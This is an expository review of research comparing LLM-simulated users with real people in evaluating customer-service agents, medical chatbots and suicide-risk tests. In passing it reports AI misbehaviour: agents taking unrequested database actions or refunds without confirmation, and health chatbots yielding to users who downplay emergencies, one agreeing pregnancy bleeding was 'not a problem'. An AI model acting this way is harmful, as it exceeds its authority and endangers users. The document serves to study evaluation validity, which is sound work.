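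Using a larger assistant model doesn't reliably help. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini on only two of the six measures. Suh and colleagues found no significant benefit from a larger role-playing model, but a larger model trained on users' turns produced a better assistant. This makes sense if extra capacity mainly makes a model better at what its developers trained it to do. The pattern has exceptions. In tests by Gul and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol passed as human more often than the cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna, though the rates were only 10% and 5%.

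### Validation by testers

Researchers can also judge a simulator by whether it ranks systems correctly. They run it on a *tester*, a set of systems whose ranking is already known, such as a search engine and a deliberately weakened copy. The simulator passes if its results put the systems in the right order. *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) applies this method to dialogue systems by building versions of a system that differ in a chosen ability, such as finding good recommendations. Researchers can reuse these versions to check other simulators without collecting new human ratings.

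Passing one tester is weak evidence that a simulator is reliable, since a simulator that guesses will rank two systems correctly half the time. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* describes a way to combine results from many testers. A simulator's reliability score rises when it passes reliable testers, and a tester's score rises when reliable simulators pass it. However, simulators that share a fault can raise the scores of testers that don't expose it. If every simulated caller readily answers four questions at once, a tester that favors systems that ask four at once will look reliable.

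It can also be fairly easy for a simulator to pass a test of how well it ranks systems. *SimEval-IR* (2026) tested three kinds of simulated searcher that respond to how relevant a result is, using ten search systems and four datasets. In all 12 combinations of simulator and dataset, Kendall's τ between the simulated ranking and the reference ranking was at least 0.77. More realistic simulators tended to rank systems better, but the correlations were modest, between 0.22 and 0.43 in absolute value with two datasets pooled.

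A simulator can agree with human judgements without simulating a realistic user. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) ranked 12 search systems by a simulated user's satisfaction with the results. The rank correlation (τ) with rankings based on human relevance judgements was 0.66 on one year's data and 0.91 on each of two others. The agreement persisted after the user's persona was removed, because it came from the model's ability to judge whether a passage was relevant.

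The same project shows how a simulator that ranks systems well can still overstate how well they serve people. The model prompted to write as a user averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and longer, clearer requests are easier to answer. On turns where real users' queries found nothing relevant, the prompted model's queries found a relevant passage 57% of the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculate that this overestimate is large enough to change a decision about whether to deploy a system. Telling the model to write tersely reduced the bias but didn't remove it. After they trained a model on real users' messages, they could no longer detect a bias.

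## Customer-service agents tested with simulated customers and with people

τ-bench is a widely used test in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated customer. In 2026 two groups of researchers repeated it with people as the customers, keeping the agent and the scoring the same. Their results show how well an agent's success with simulated customers predicts its success with people.

### How τ-bench works

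*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that works for an invented online shop or airline. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders, and a policy to follow, such as a ban on changing basic economy tickets. Another language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. It follows a written instruction that the agent never sees, and it can't see what the agent does in the database.

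One simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both savings. When the conversation ends, a program calculates the score

r = r(action) × r(output).

The action factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the only correct one. In this case, the only change must be the return of the bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card. The output factor is 1 if the agent's messages contain the two figures the customer asked for, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent fails if either factor is 0.

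The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The scoring works only if each instruction has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran trials with an agent and reworded the instructions until they found no ambiguity. As a result, the instructions specify what each simulated customer wants in unusual detail, often including a second choice.

Yao and colleagues also found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%. The same two models played the agent and the customer each time, and the attempts differed only in the models' random sampling, so the agent may be even less consistent with eight different people.

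### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants read a τ-bench instruction, played the customer it described in a chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey. They collected three human conversations for each of the 165 tasks, or 495 in all. They also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

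The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, with a success rate as high as 77.8%. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest rate would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, but people had about 36. Chance could plausibly move the human figure by about four points either way, which is too little to explain the difference.

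Four of the 31 models had special training to imitate people, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than it did with people. One of the four, UserLM-8b, was trained to write the user's side of recorded conversations. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

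### How the simulated customers behaved

GPT-4o was far more polite than the participants, and it almost never sent the very short messages that they often did.

| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a polite expression | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Have three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Suggest a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

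These figures come from matching words and phrases, so they are approximate. The word "instead", for example, counts as suggesting a different approach.

Two of the recorded conversations, both about returning an air purifier, show how such differences can affect the agent. When the agent asked for identification, the participant typed only a name and ZIP code, and the agent hit an authentication error and asked again. GPT-4o gave the same name and ZIP code in full sentences, and the agent found the order immediately. The participant needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

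In the other task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The participant repeatedly wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip.

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into an index of likeness to people, which runs from 0 to 100. For each feature of behaviour, they compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

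score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

Equal values score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The researchers average such scores within four areas: communication style, giving information, asking for clarification and reacting to errors. The index is the average of those four scores and two others, which measure how closely the agent's success rates and the survey answers match the human ones.

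The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when one batch of participants was compared with another. DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to people in its reactions to errors (87.6) but not in its communication style (45.1). Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Telling the model to behave more like a person made the results less accurate when Zhou and colleagues tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, which was closer to the human rate of 11% on those tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, when the human rate was 6%. The share of emotional messages fell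 from 1.3%, which had matched the human rate, to 0.7%, even though the model had been told to show frustration.

### Measuring the error in success rates

The other study, *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, looked at how the error varies between easy and hard tasks. The researchers ran each retail task five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six groups by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three tasks from each. People from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted these 18 tasks with the same agent, four tasks per person. The nine groups of participants, defined by country, dialect and age, had about 40 people each, except for one group of 22.

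The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50.0% in simulation. The 50.0% follows from the study's design, which used equal numbers of tasks with simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. On all 115 retail tasks, the same pair of models succeeded 67.8% of the time.

The researchers measured the mismatch by calibration error, the average gap across groups of tasks:

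E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|.

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people in group i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the group's share of the human conversations. For the two groups with the largest errors among US participants, giving each equal weight, the calculation is:

| Tasks the agent solved in simulation | Simulated | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
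| Three times in five | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |
| Average | 30% | 34.9% | 25.9 points |

The average success rates differ by only 4.9 points because the simulation underestimated success for one group and overestimated it for the other. Calibration error, which includes the full size of each gap, was 15.1 points across all six groups.

Some of that is noise, because each simulated rate rests on only 15 conversations. Tasks that appear to have a 60% success rate could easily have a long-run rate of 50% or 70%. Even people don't predict other people perfectly. Zhou and colleagues found a calibration error of 8.1 points between batches of participants, and errors from 8.1 to 33.9 points for their 31 simulators.

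Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of the simulators in that study but scored only 60.3 on the likeness index. DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored highest on that index, had a calibration error of 11.9 points. A developer who chose a simulator by its likeness to people would therefore have missed the one that best predicted success.

The choice of simulator also affects the overall result. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulated customer, the agent's score on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. No people attempted the full set, so the study can't show which figure is closer to the agent's score with real customers. An agent's score therefore means little unless the developer names the simulated customer. Inspect Evals, a UK government library of AI tests, names it for the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, reporting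 that GPT-5 solved 82.5% of retail tasks with GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer.

### Dialect, age and country

A single simulated success rate can be accurate for one group and wrong for another. Seshadri and colleagues compared White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. They also recruited people aged 18 to 34 in the other three countries.

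| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated rate of 50.0% was almost exactly right on average for speakers of Standard American English, but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The dialect difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They estimated that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

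Among Americans aged 55 and over, the gap between dialects was almost 19 percentage points (52.1% against 33.4%). This result is less certain because only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

The study doesn't establish why the agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The recruitment did not separate dialect from race, and the two groups' messages were similar in length and politeness. The agent more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, for these speakers (39.0% of conversations, against 25.2% for the other group), so it may have misunderstood them, or they may have described the tasks differently. A developer who tested only with the standard simulated customer would have missed the difference.

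Changing the simulator's instructions reduced calibration error for some participants and increased it for others. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants and increased it by 8.6 for Kenyans. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks into groups again after each change. With the less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different group. Tasks can easily change groups by chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 60% succeeds exactly three times in five only about 35% of the time.

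### Do simulated customers make agents look better or worse?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make agents look better than they are. Seshadri and colleagues report that simulation underestimates agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. These results conflict less than they seem to.

Seshadri and colleagues' hardest tasks were those the agent never solved in simulation. A simulated success rate of 0% can't be an overestimate, and any success with people makes it an underestimate. Some tasks also fell into this group by chance. If the agent's true success rate on a task with the simulated customer is 20%, it will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's average success across all 31 simulators, which makes a task much less likely to be classed as hard by chance.

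The published averages suggest that simulation also overestimated success for the US participants, in every group except the one at 0%. If the six groups carry equal weight, their gaps add up to about 91 points (6 × 15.1), and the two groups in the worked example account for 52 of those. If the other four groups were all overestimates, the simulated average would be about 4.8 points too high, which matches the difference between the published 50.0% and 45.2%.

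The size of the overestimate still differs between the studies, but they differ in too many other ways to tell why. Zhou and colleagues used a newer agent, many more simulators, and both retail and airline tasks.

Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse by making mistakes. For *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), two reviewers checked each conversation in a set for errors by the simulated customer. They found errors in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. Errors prevented the agent from completing the task in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones. For the original benchmark, Yao and colleagues had blamed the simulated customer for only 2% to 4% of the failed airline conversations they examined.

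Simulated customers raise an agent's success rate when they are cooperative and lower it when they make mistakes, and the net effect depends on the model and the task. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated result by subtracting a standard amount.

### People pretending to be customers

The participants in both studies were acting, which could make the human success rates too low. Real customers know what they want and can change their minds, but a participant has to remember a paragraph of someone else's wishes and may fail the task by forgetting one. In one task in *Lost in Simulation*, the customer has only $1,131 of credit left on their card and wants to split the payment. If that isn't possible, their fallbacks are, in order, to cancel the most expensive item, to switch everything to the cheapest options, and to cancel the order.

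Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers to the customer alone. Some of the people's mistakes probably came from confusion that real customers would share. But if many came from playing a customer rather than being one, the study overstates how much simulation overestimates the agents' success.

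Zhou and colleagues tried to screen out human conversations with careless acting by using GPT-5. They checked its judgments against 51 conversations that one of the researchers had labelled. GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones and wrongly accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones. Screening may also have removed people who were confused in the way real customers are, which would make the human success rate too high and the gap too small.

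Each study also tested people with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulators, and the simulators ranked in much the same order on the likeness index. But no people talked to the second agent, so the human success rate with it is unknown. This matters because agents have improved quickly. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page already lists the successor benchmark as saturated, so simulated customers may no longer reveal much about how the best agents differ.

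### Automatic scores and people's judgments

The human success rates come from the same automatic scoring as the simulated ones, and the participants often disagreed with it. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as passes. They therefore reported success about as often after a fail as after a pass.

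The people could still have been wrong. Customers can't see the database, so someone whose refund has gone to the wrong card may leave the conversation satisfied. An agent that correctly refuses a request can pass even though the customer gets nothing they wanted. But the scoring accepts only one final state of the database, so it fails an agent that finds another solution the customer would be happy with.

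Using a language model to fill in the survey doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a scale two points wide, and its overall rating was too high by 18% of the scale.

Some of the benchmark's answer keys are also wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. A companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights when the policy forbids it, so an agent that follows the policy fails those tasks.

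An agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, or about 16% of all 165 tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025). It passes these tasks because the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged and the agent doesn't have to supply any particular information. The tasks can still show whether a customer talks the agent into something it should refuse, but an agent that crashes passes them just as one that sensibly refuses does.

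These faults affect the success rates more than they affect the comparison between people and simulators, because both faced the same tasks. They could still widen or narrow the gap. For example, a task that an agent passes whatever the customer says adds nothing to the gap.

### Task success and safety

Both studies measured whether the agent completed a task, but not whether it caused harm. An agent that gives up gets the same score of 0 as one that cancels the wrong flight. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent might return an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy, and still receive full marks.

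Many failures involve changes that matter to the customer. *SABER* (2025) analysed τ-bench conversations and found that errors in actions that change the database, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, were the decisive predictors of failure. On the airline tasks, each additional deviation in the number of these actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 92%, depending on the model. But the deviations include both missing changes and unwanted ones, which can have very different consequences.

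The closest thing to a safety result is Seshadri and colleagues' count of conversations in which the agent took actions beyond the correct ones. It did so in 5.6% of simulated conversations, 9.5% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English, and 10.7% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If the difference is real, simulation missed almost half of these errors. But the 5.6% represents only five of 90 simulated conversations (18 tasks with five runs each), so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%.

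The two studies are good evidence against assuming that a language model can stand in for customers without a human check. They don't show how far a simulated rate of harm would be from the real one, or in which direction, but the error could be large compared with the rates that safety claims are usually about. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of simulated conversations. If that rate were too low by 1.4 points, a tenth of the largest overestimate of the overall success rate by any simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study, the true rate would be 2.4%.

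Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The results with people could also help correct the simulated ones. To support a safety claim, the smaller study would have to count how often the harm occurs. For instance, a developer who wants to show that an agent won't issue improper refunds needs to test it with people who have a reason to keep pressing for one.

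## Medical chatbots tested with simulated patients and with the public

In 2024, researchers at Oxford ran a randomised trial of whether chatbots help members of the public work out what is wrong with them and where to go for care. They then ran the same test with a language model in place of each participant. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, report that the simulated patients did better than the people and were poor predictors of which cases people would get wrong.

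### The Oxford trial

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

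The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Each described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and deliberately included irrelevant details. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any condition on that list counted as correct.

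The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the three models, 60 times per scenario. For the simulation, GPT-4o played every patient. It read a scenario, discussed it with one of the three models, and answered the same two questions. Each combination of model and scenario had ten simulated patients, for a total of 300.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
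|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |

A developer who relied on the simulation would expect about 39 in every 100 users to name no relevant condition, but at least 65 in every 100 real users named none. The simulated patients chose the right level of care about as often as the models did alone, so the simulation did not indicate that adding a person to the conversation would make those choices less accurate.

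The chatbots didn't help people name a relevant condition or choose the right level of care. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts the control group's success rate below about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and 43.0% of all responses to that question were right. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

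### How well the simulation predicted the human results

A simulation that is too optimistic on average could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a regression line for each model, predicting the human success rate on each scenario from the simulated patients' rate. A slope of 1 would mean that the predicted human rate rises by one percentage point for each point the simulated rate rises, and a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated rate does not help predict the human rate.

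| Model consulted | Slope for level of care | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation did not predict how often people named the right conditions, and it only weakly predicted how often they chose the right level of care. The slope for level of care probably makes the simulation look slightly worse than it was, because the simulated rates swung between extremes while the human rates varied less, which by itself flattens the line. Each line is also based on only ten scenarios, so the uncertainty is large, but none of the slopes' uncertainty ranges comes near 1.

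The simulated patients varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. If each patient had an even chance of choosing correctly, all ten results would match in about one in 500 sets. Testing ten simulated patients therefore gave little more information than testing one.

### Where the human conversations failed

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the human conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

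The models then had less information. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of all its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average is about 69%, compared with 94.9% when the models read the whole scenario.

The models caused some of that loss. Two people described the bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another participant was given part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, though all the participants lived in the UK.

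The models also did little to draw out what people had omitted. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 12 of the trial's longer conversations by standards used to select medical students. The models were polite but rarely asked the targeted questions a doctor would. In one conversation, a participant reported bad stomach pain lasting up to an hour after big meals. The model suggested overeating as the cause and recommended smaller meals, without asking how long this had been going on or whether there were other symptoms. The participant had to bring up seeing a doctor.

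The largest loss of relevant conditions came after the models had made their suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose barely better than at random. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but reached the final answer in 34.5% at most, so people kept it roughly half the time.

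The scoring may exaggerate the overall drop. A list of conditions counted as correct if it contained one match, so a longer list had a better chance, and the models answering alone may well have listed more conditions than people did. The question about the level of care doesn't have this problem, and the gap there between the models alone and people using them was smaller, at about 12 points or more.

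### Why the simulated patient failed differently

The simulated patient and the participants both had the full case description, but the simulated patient, GPT-4o, could make better use of it. Given the scenarios alone, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time. When it played the patient, the researchers told it that it had no medical knowledge and should use lay language. Those instructions change how it writes but don't remove what it has learned, so it can still pick out the symptoms that matter. A person who doesn't know that a stiff neck with a headache can signal an emergency has no particular reason to mention the stiff neck.

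The same knowledge helps GPT-4o at the end of the conversation, when it can compare the chatbot's two or three suggestions with the description and recognise the right one. People did worst at this step. Participants also had habits that there was no reason to expect from simulated patients. Several mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the answers they got. One seems to have deliberately held back information to check the model's suggestions against it later.

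This explanation fits the results, but Bean and colleagues did not test it, and it doesn't account for all of them. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 34 percentage points less often than the models alone, so they lost information too. The slopes near zero indicate that they didn't lose it in the same scenarios as people.

### Simulated patients in clinical benchmarks

Developers use simulated patients mostly to test whether a model can make a diagnosis by asking questions. In *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026), the model being tested plays a doctor and gets 20 turns. A second agent plays the patient and is given the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis. A third supplies medical test results on request, and a fourth compares the doctor's diagnosis with the correct one. Many of the cases come from medical licensing questions. GPT-4 rearranged these into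 separate files for each agent, and the researchers then checked the files.

*AgentClinic* tests whether the model collects enough information, which exam questions don't. In a sample of cases, GPT-4 as the doctor obtained 67% of the relevant facts on average, with 72% in the cases it got right and 63% in those it got wrong. But the doctor agent names the diagnosis, so the score doesn't depend on whether the patient understood it. A chatbot could do well on *AgentClinic* even if people failed to act on half of its correct suggestions.

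Diagnostic accuracy varied modestly with the model that played the patient. As the doctor, GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did and 46% when Mixtral did. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 patients give the doctor more information. When asked about recent infections, one GPT-4 patient mentioned a couple of colds and a stomach bug, whereas GPT-3.5 patients more often just repeated the question as a denial. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), changing the patient model hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 29% and 31% on 100 cases, though all the simulated patients could share the same fault.

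Most checks on these simulated patients don't measure how closely they resemble real ones. For *TeleMedBench* (2026), language models judged whether the patient's statements agreed with the case record, and found 98% to almost 100% agreement. This rules out invented symptoms, but real patients forget, misremember and contradict their records, so a perfect score could indicate an unrealistic patient. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two physicians audited 32 consultations, judging whether a real patient could plausibly have said each line. A simulated patient can pass that test on every line and still be far more forthcoming than most people. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems with simulated patients.

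A simulated patient can expose a fault without being typical, like the adversarial jaywalker in driving tests. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people in India, South Africa and Kenya use on WhatsApp. Local staff compared the simulated users with samples of earlier conversations and asked for changes until they found the simulated users representative. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but backed down when the user minimised the symptoms. One agreed with a pregnant user that her vaginal bleeding was "not a problem". The researchers wrote this pushback into the scenarios, so the tests can't show how often real users do this. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the method.

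### Comparisons with patient actors and real patients

Real consultations are private, so researchers often compare simulated patients with actors who play patients for medical students. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the clinicians' questions from 21 recorded consultations about breathing problems. The actors used 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o (11.8) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.2) came close, but several models used about 40 and one used 90. All ten stuck more closely to the question than the actors did and used fewer hesitations and fillers.

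GPT-4o's replies were about the right length here, but when it played the patient in the Oxford trial, it predicted people's results badly. The comparison is loose because the instructions differed, but the patient's task was also different. Patients in the recorded consultations only had to answer a clinician's questions, while the Oxford participants had to decide for themselves what was worth saying.

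That difference may explain why another medical system did much better with real people. Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, had been refined using simulated patients and had matched or beaten doctors in earlier tests with patient actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic talked to AMIE before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%), and its first choice was right in 55 (56%). Doctors who didn't know which diagnoses came from AMIE rated them about as highly as the clinic's own.

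AMIE runs the interview, choosing questions to fill gaps in its information. It then summarises what it has gathered and asks the patient to correct it. The result therefore depends less on what patients think to mention, so a simulated patient needs to reproduce fewer human habits accurately.

The study is encouraging but doesn't measure predictive validity, because no one ran the same cases with simulated patients. It also has no equivalent of the step where the Oxford participants lost most, since AMIE, not the patient, produced the list of diagnoses that went to the doctor or nurse practitioner before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, these clinicians reported having had no chance to read AMIE's material beforehand. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. The doctors watching the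 conversations never had to stop one for safety reasons, but with 100 patients the true rate of such stops could still be around 3%.

Other studies by Google support the idea that the chatbot should take the lead. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people who had their own health questions preferred a model that asked about their circumstances before answering. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 802 US adults to either a chatbot that guided them through preparing for an appointment or a plain chatbot built on the same model. The guided conversations fitted the person's health context 98.9% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the plain chatbot. Neither result shows whether people made better decisions about their care.

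### Objections to the trial

The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms from a written description, so they lacked the worry that might make a real patient read more carefully or ask again. They also couldn't answer questions that the description didn't cover, whereas someone with a real headache can say whether bending down makes it worse. But they had a tidy written summary to copy from, which a real patient doesn't, so the task may have been harder or easier than in real life. Because the control group worked under the same conditions, this matters less for the finding that chatbots didn't help than for the size of the gap between the participants and simulated patients.

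The simulation was also limited. Bean and colleagues added it after registering their plan for the trial, and they used one model with one set of instructions. The instructions came from earlier medical benchmarks, so the result is relevant to common practice, but a simulator trained on real users' messages might predict better.

The most obvious objection is that people used these models between August and October 2024, and models have improved a lot since. There doesn't appear to be a direct replication with newer ones. The closest tests use written cases without human participants. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, and found that it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Its advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent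 care, when the case included family or friends playing down the symptoms.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the 52% comes from 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes, which cover only asthma attacks and a complication of diabetes. The researchers tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the original cases, varying the wording and the form of answer required. They concluded that the evaluation format affects the measured failure rate. If rewording a written case can change the result, a test without human participants is a poor substitute for repeating the trial.

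Greater medical knowledge alone would probably not change the Oxford result on naming conditions, because the models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested without people. Newer models could do better by asking more questions. But even if better questions led a model to mention a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, and people still included it in their answers only half the time, about 48% of people would name one, roughly the same as in the control group. To do better than a search engine, the chatbot would also have to make clear which of its suggestions to take seriously.

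## Simulated vulnerable users in chatbot safety tests

The Oxford researchers could check their simulated patients against real people because imagining an illness is harmless. The same trial on suicide would have meant letting people in danger talk to a chatbot that might make things worse. Developers therefore test chatbots on simulated users, including children, people with delusions and people at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT.

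### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. Researchers at Spring Health, a mental health company, introduced it in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025). One language model plays the user, the tested chatbot replies, and a simulated judge scores the conversation.

The current version has 100 personas. Clinicians decided that 30 should be at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at no risk. The developers assigned other characteristics, such as age, social isolation and past suicidal thoughts, at random and independently of each other. GPT-5.2 wrote the biographies, and clinicians checked the finished personas. The developers left out race and don't give the personas' names to the model that plays them, because either could lead it to act out a stereotype.

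This method covers many combinations of traits, but it doesn't reproduce a real population, in which isolation and suicidal thoughts often occur together. Since 90% of the personas are at some risk, a chatbot's score also doesn't measure how often it fails ordinary users.

Personas also differ in how openly they disclose suicidal thoughts. One may state them plainly, while another only hints at them, perhaps after many turns. The chatbot has to notice the hint and ask about it directly, and what it should do next depends on the answer. For example, if the user denies having suicidal thoughts, the judge may not penalize the chatbot for not directing them to human help. The developers recommend two conversations per persona, with up to 30 turns each.

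In early versions, the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers now tell them to write as their persona would and to leave if the chatbot has nothing more to offer. Many conversations end in apparent frustration.

The judge rates the chatbot in five areas.

| Area | Example of a serious failure |
|---|---|
| Detecting possible risk | Ignores a statement that suggests suicidal thoughts |
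| Confirming the risk | Doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts or safety |
| Guiding the user to human care | Gives no crisis resources when the user needs them |
| Supportive conversation | Blames or shames the user |
| Keeping to the limits of an AI | Encourages the user to rely on it instead of on people |

The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious failures in each area. When it finds a failure, it rates that area "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal" and moves on to the next. An area with no failures counts as "best practice".

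### Agreement on the scores

A test like this needs three checks: whether the simulated users are realistic, whether the scoring is sound, and whether the scores predict what happens to real users. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) examined realism and scoring in an earlier version of the test with ten personas. They didn't examine whether the scores predict what happens to real users, and they acknowledge that no one yet knows whether the results carry over to real conversations.

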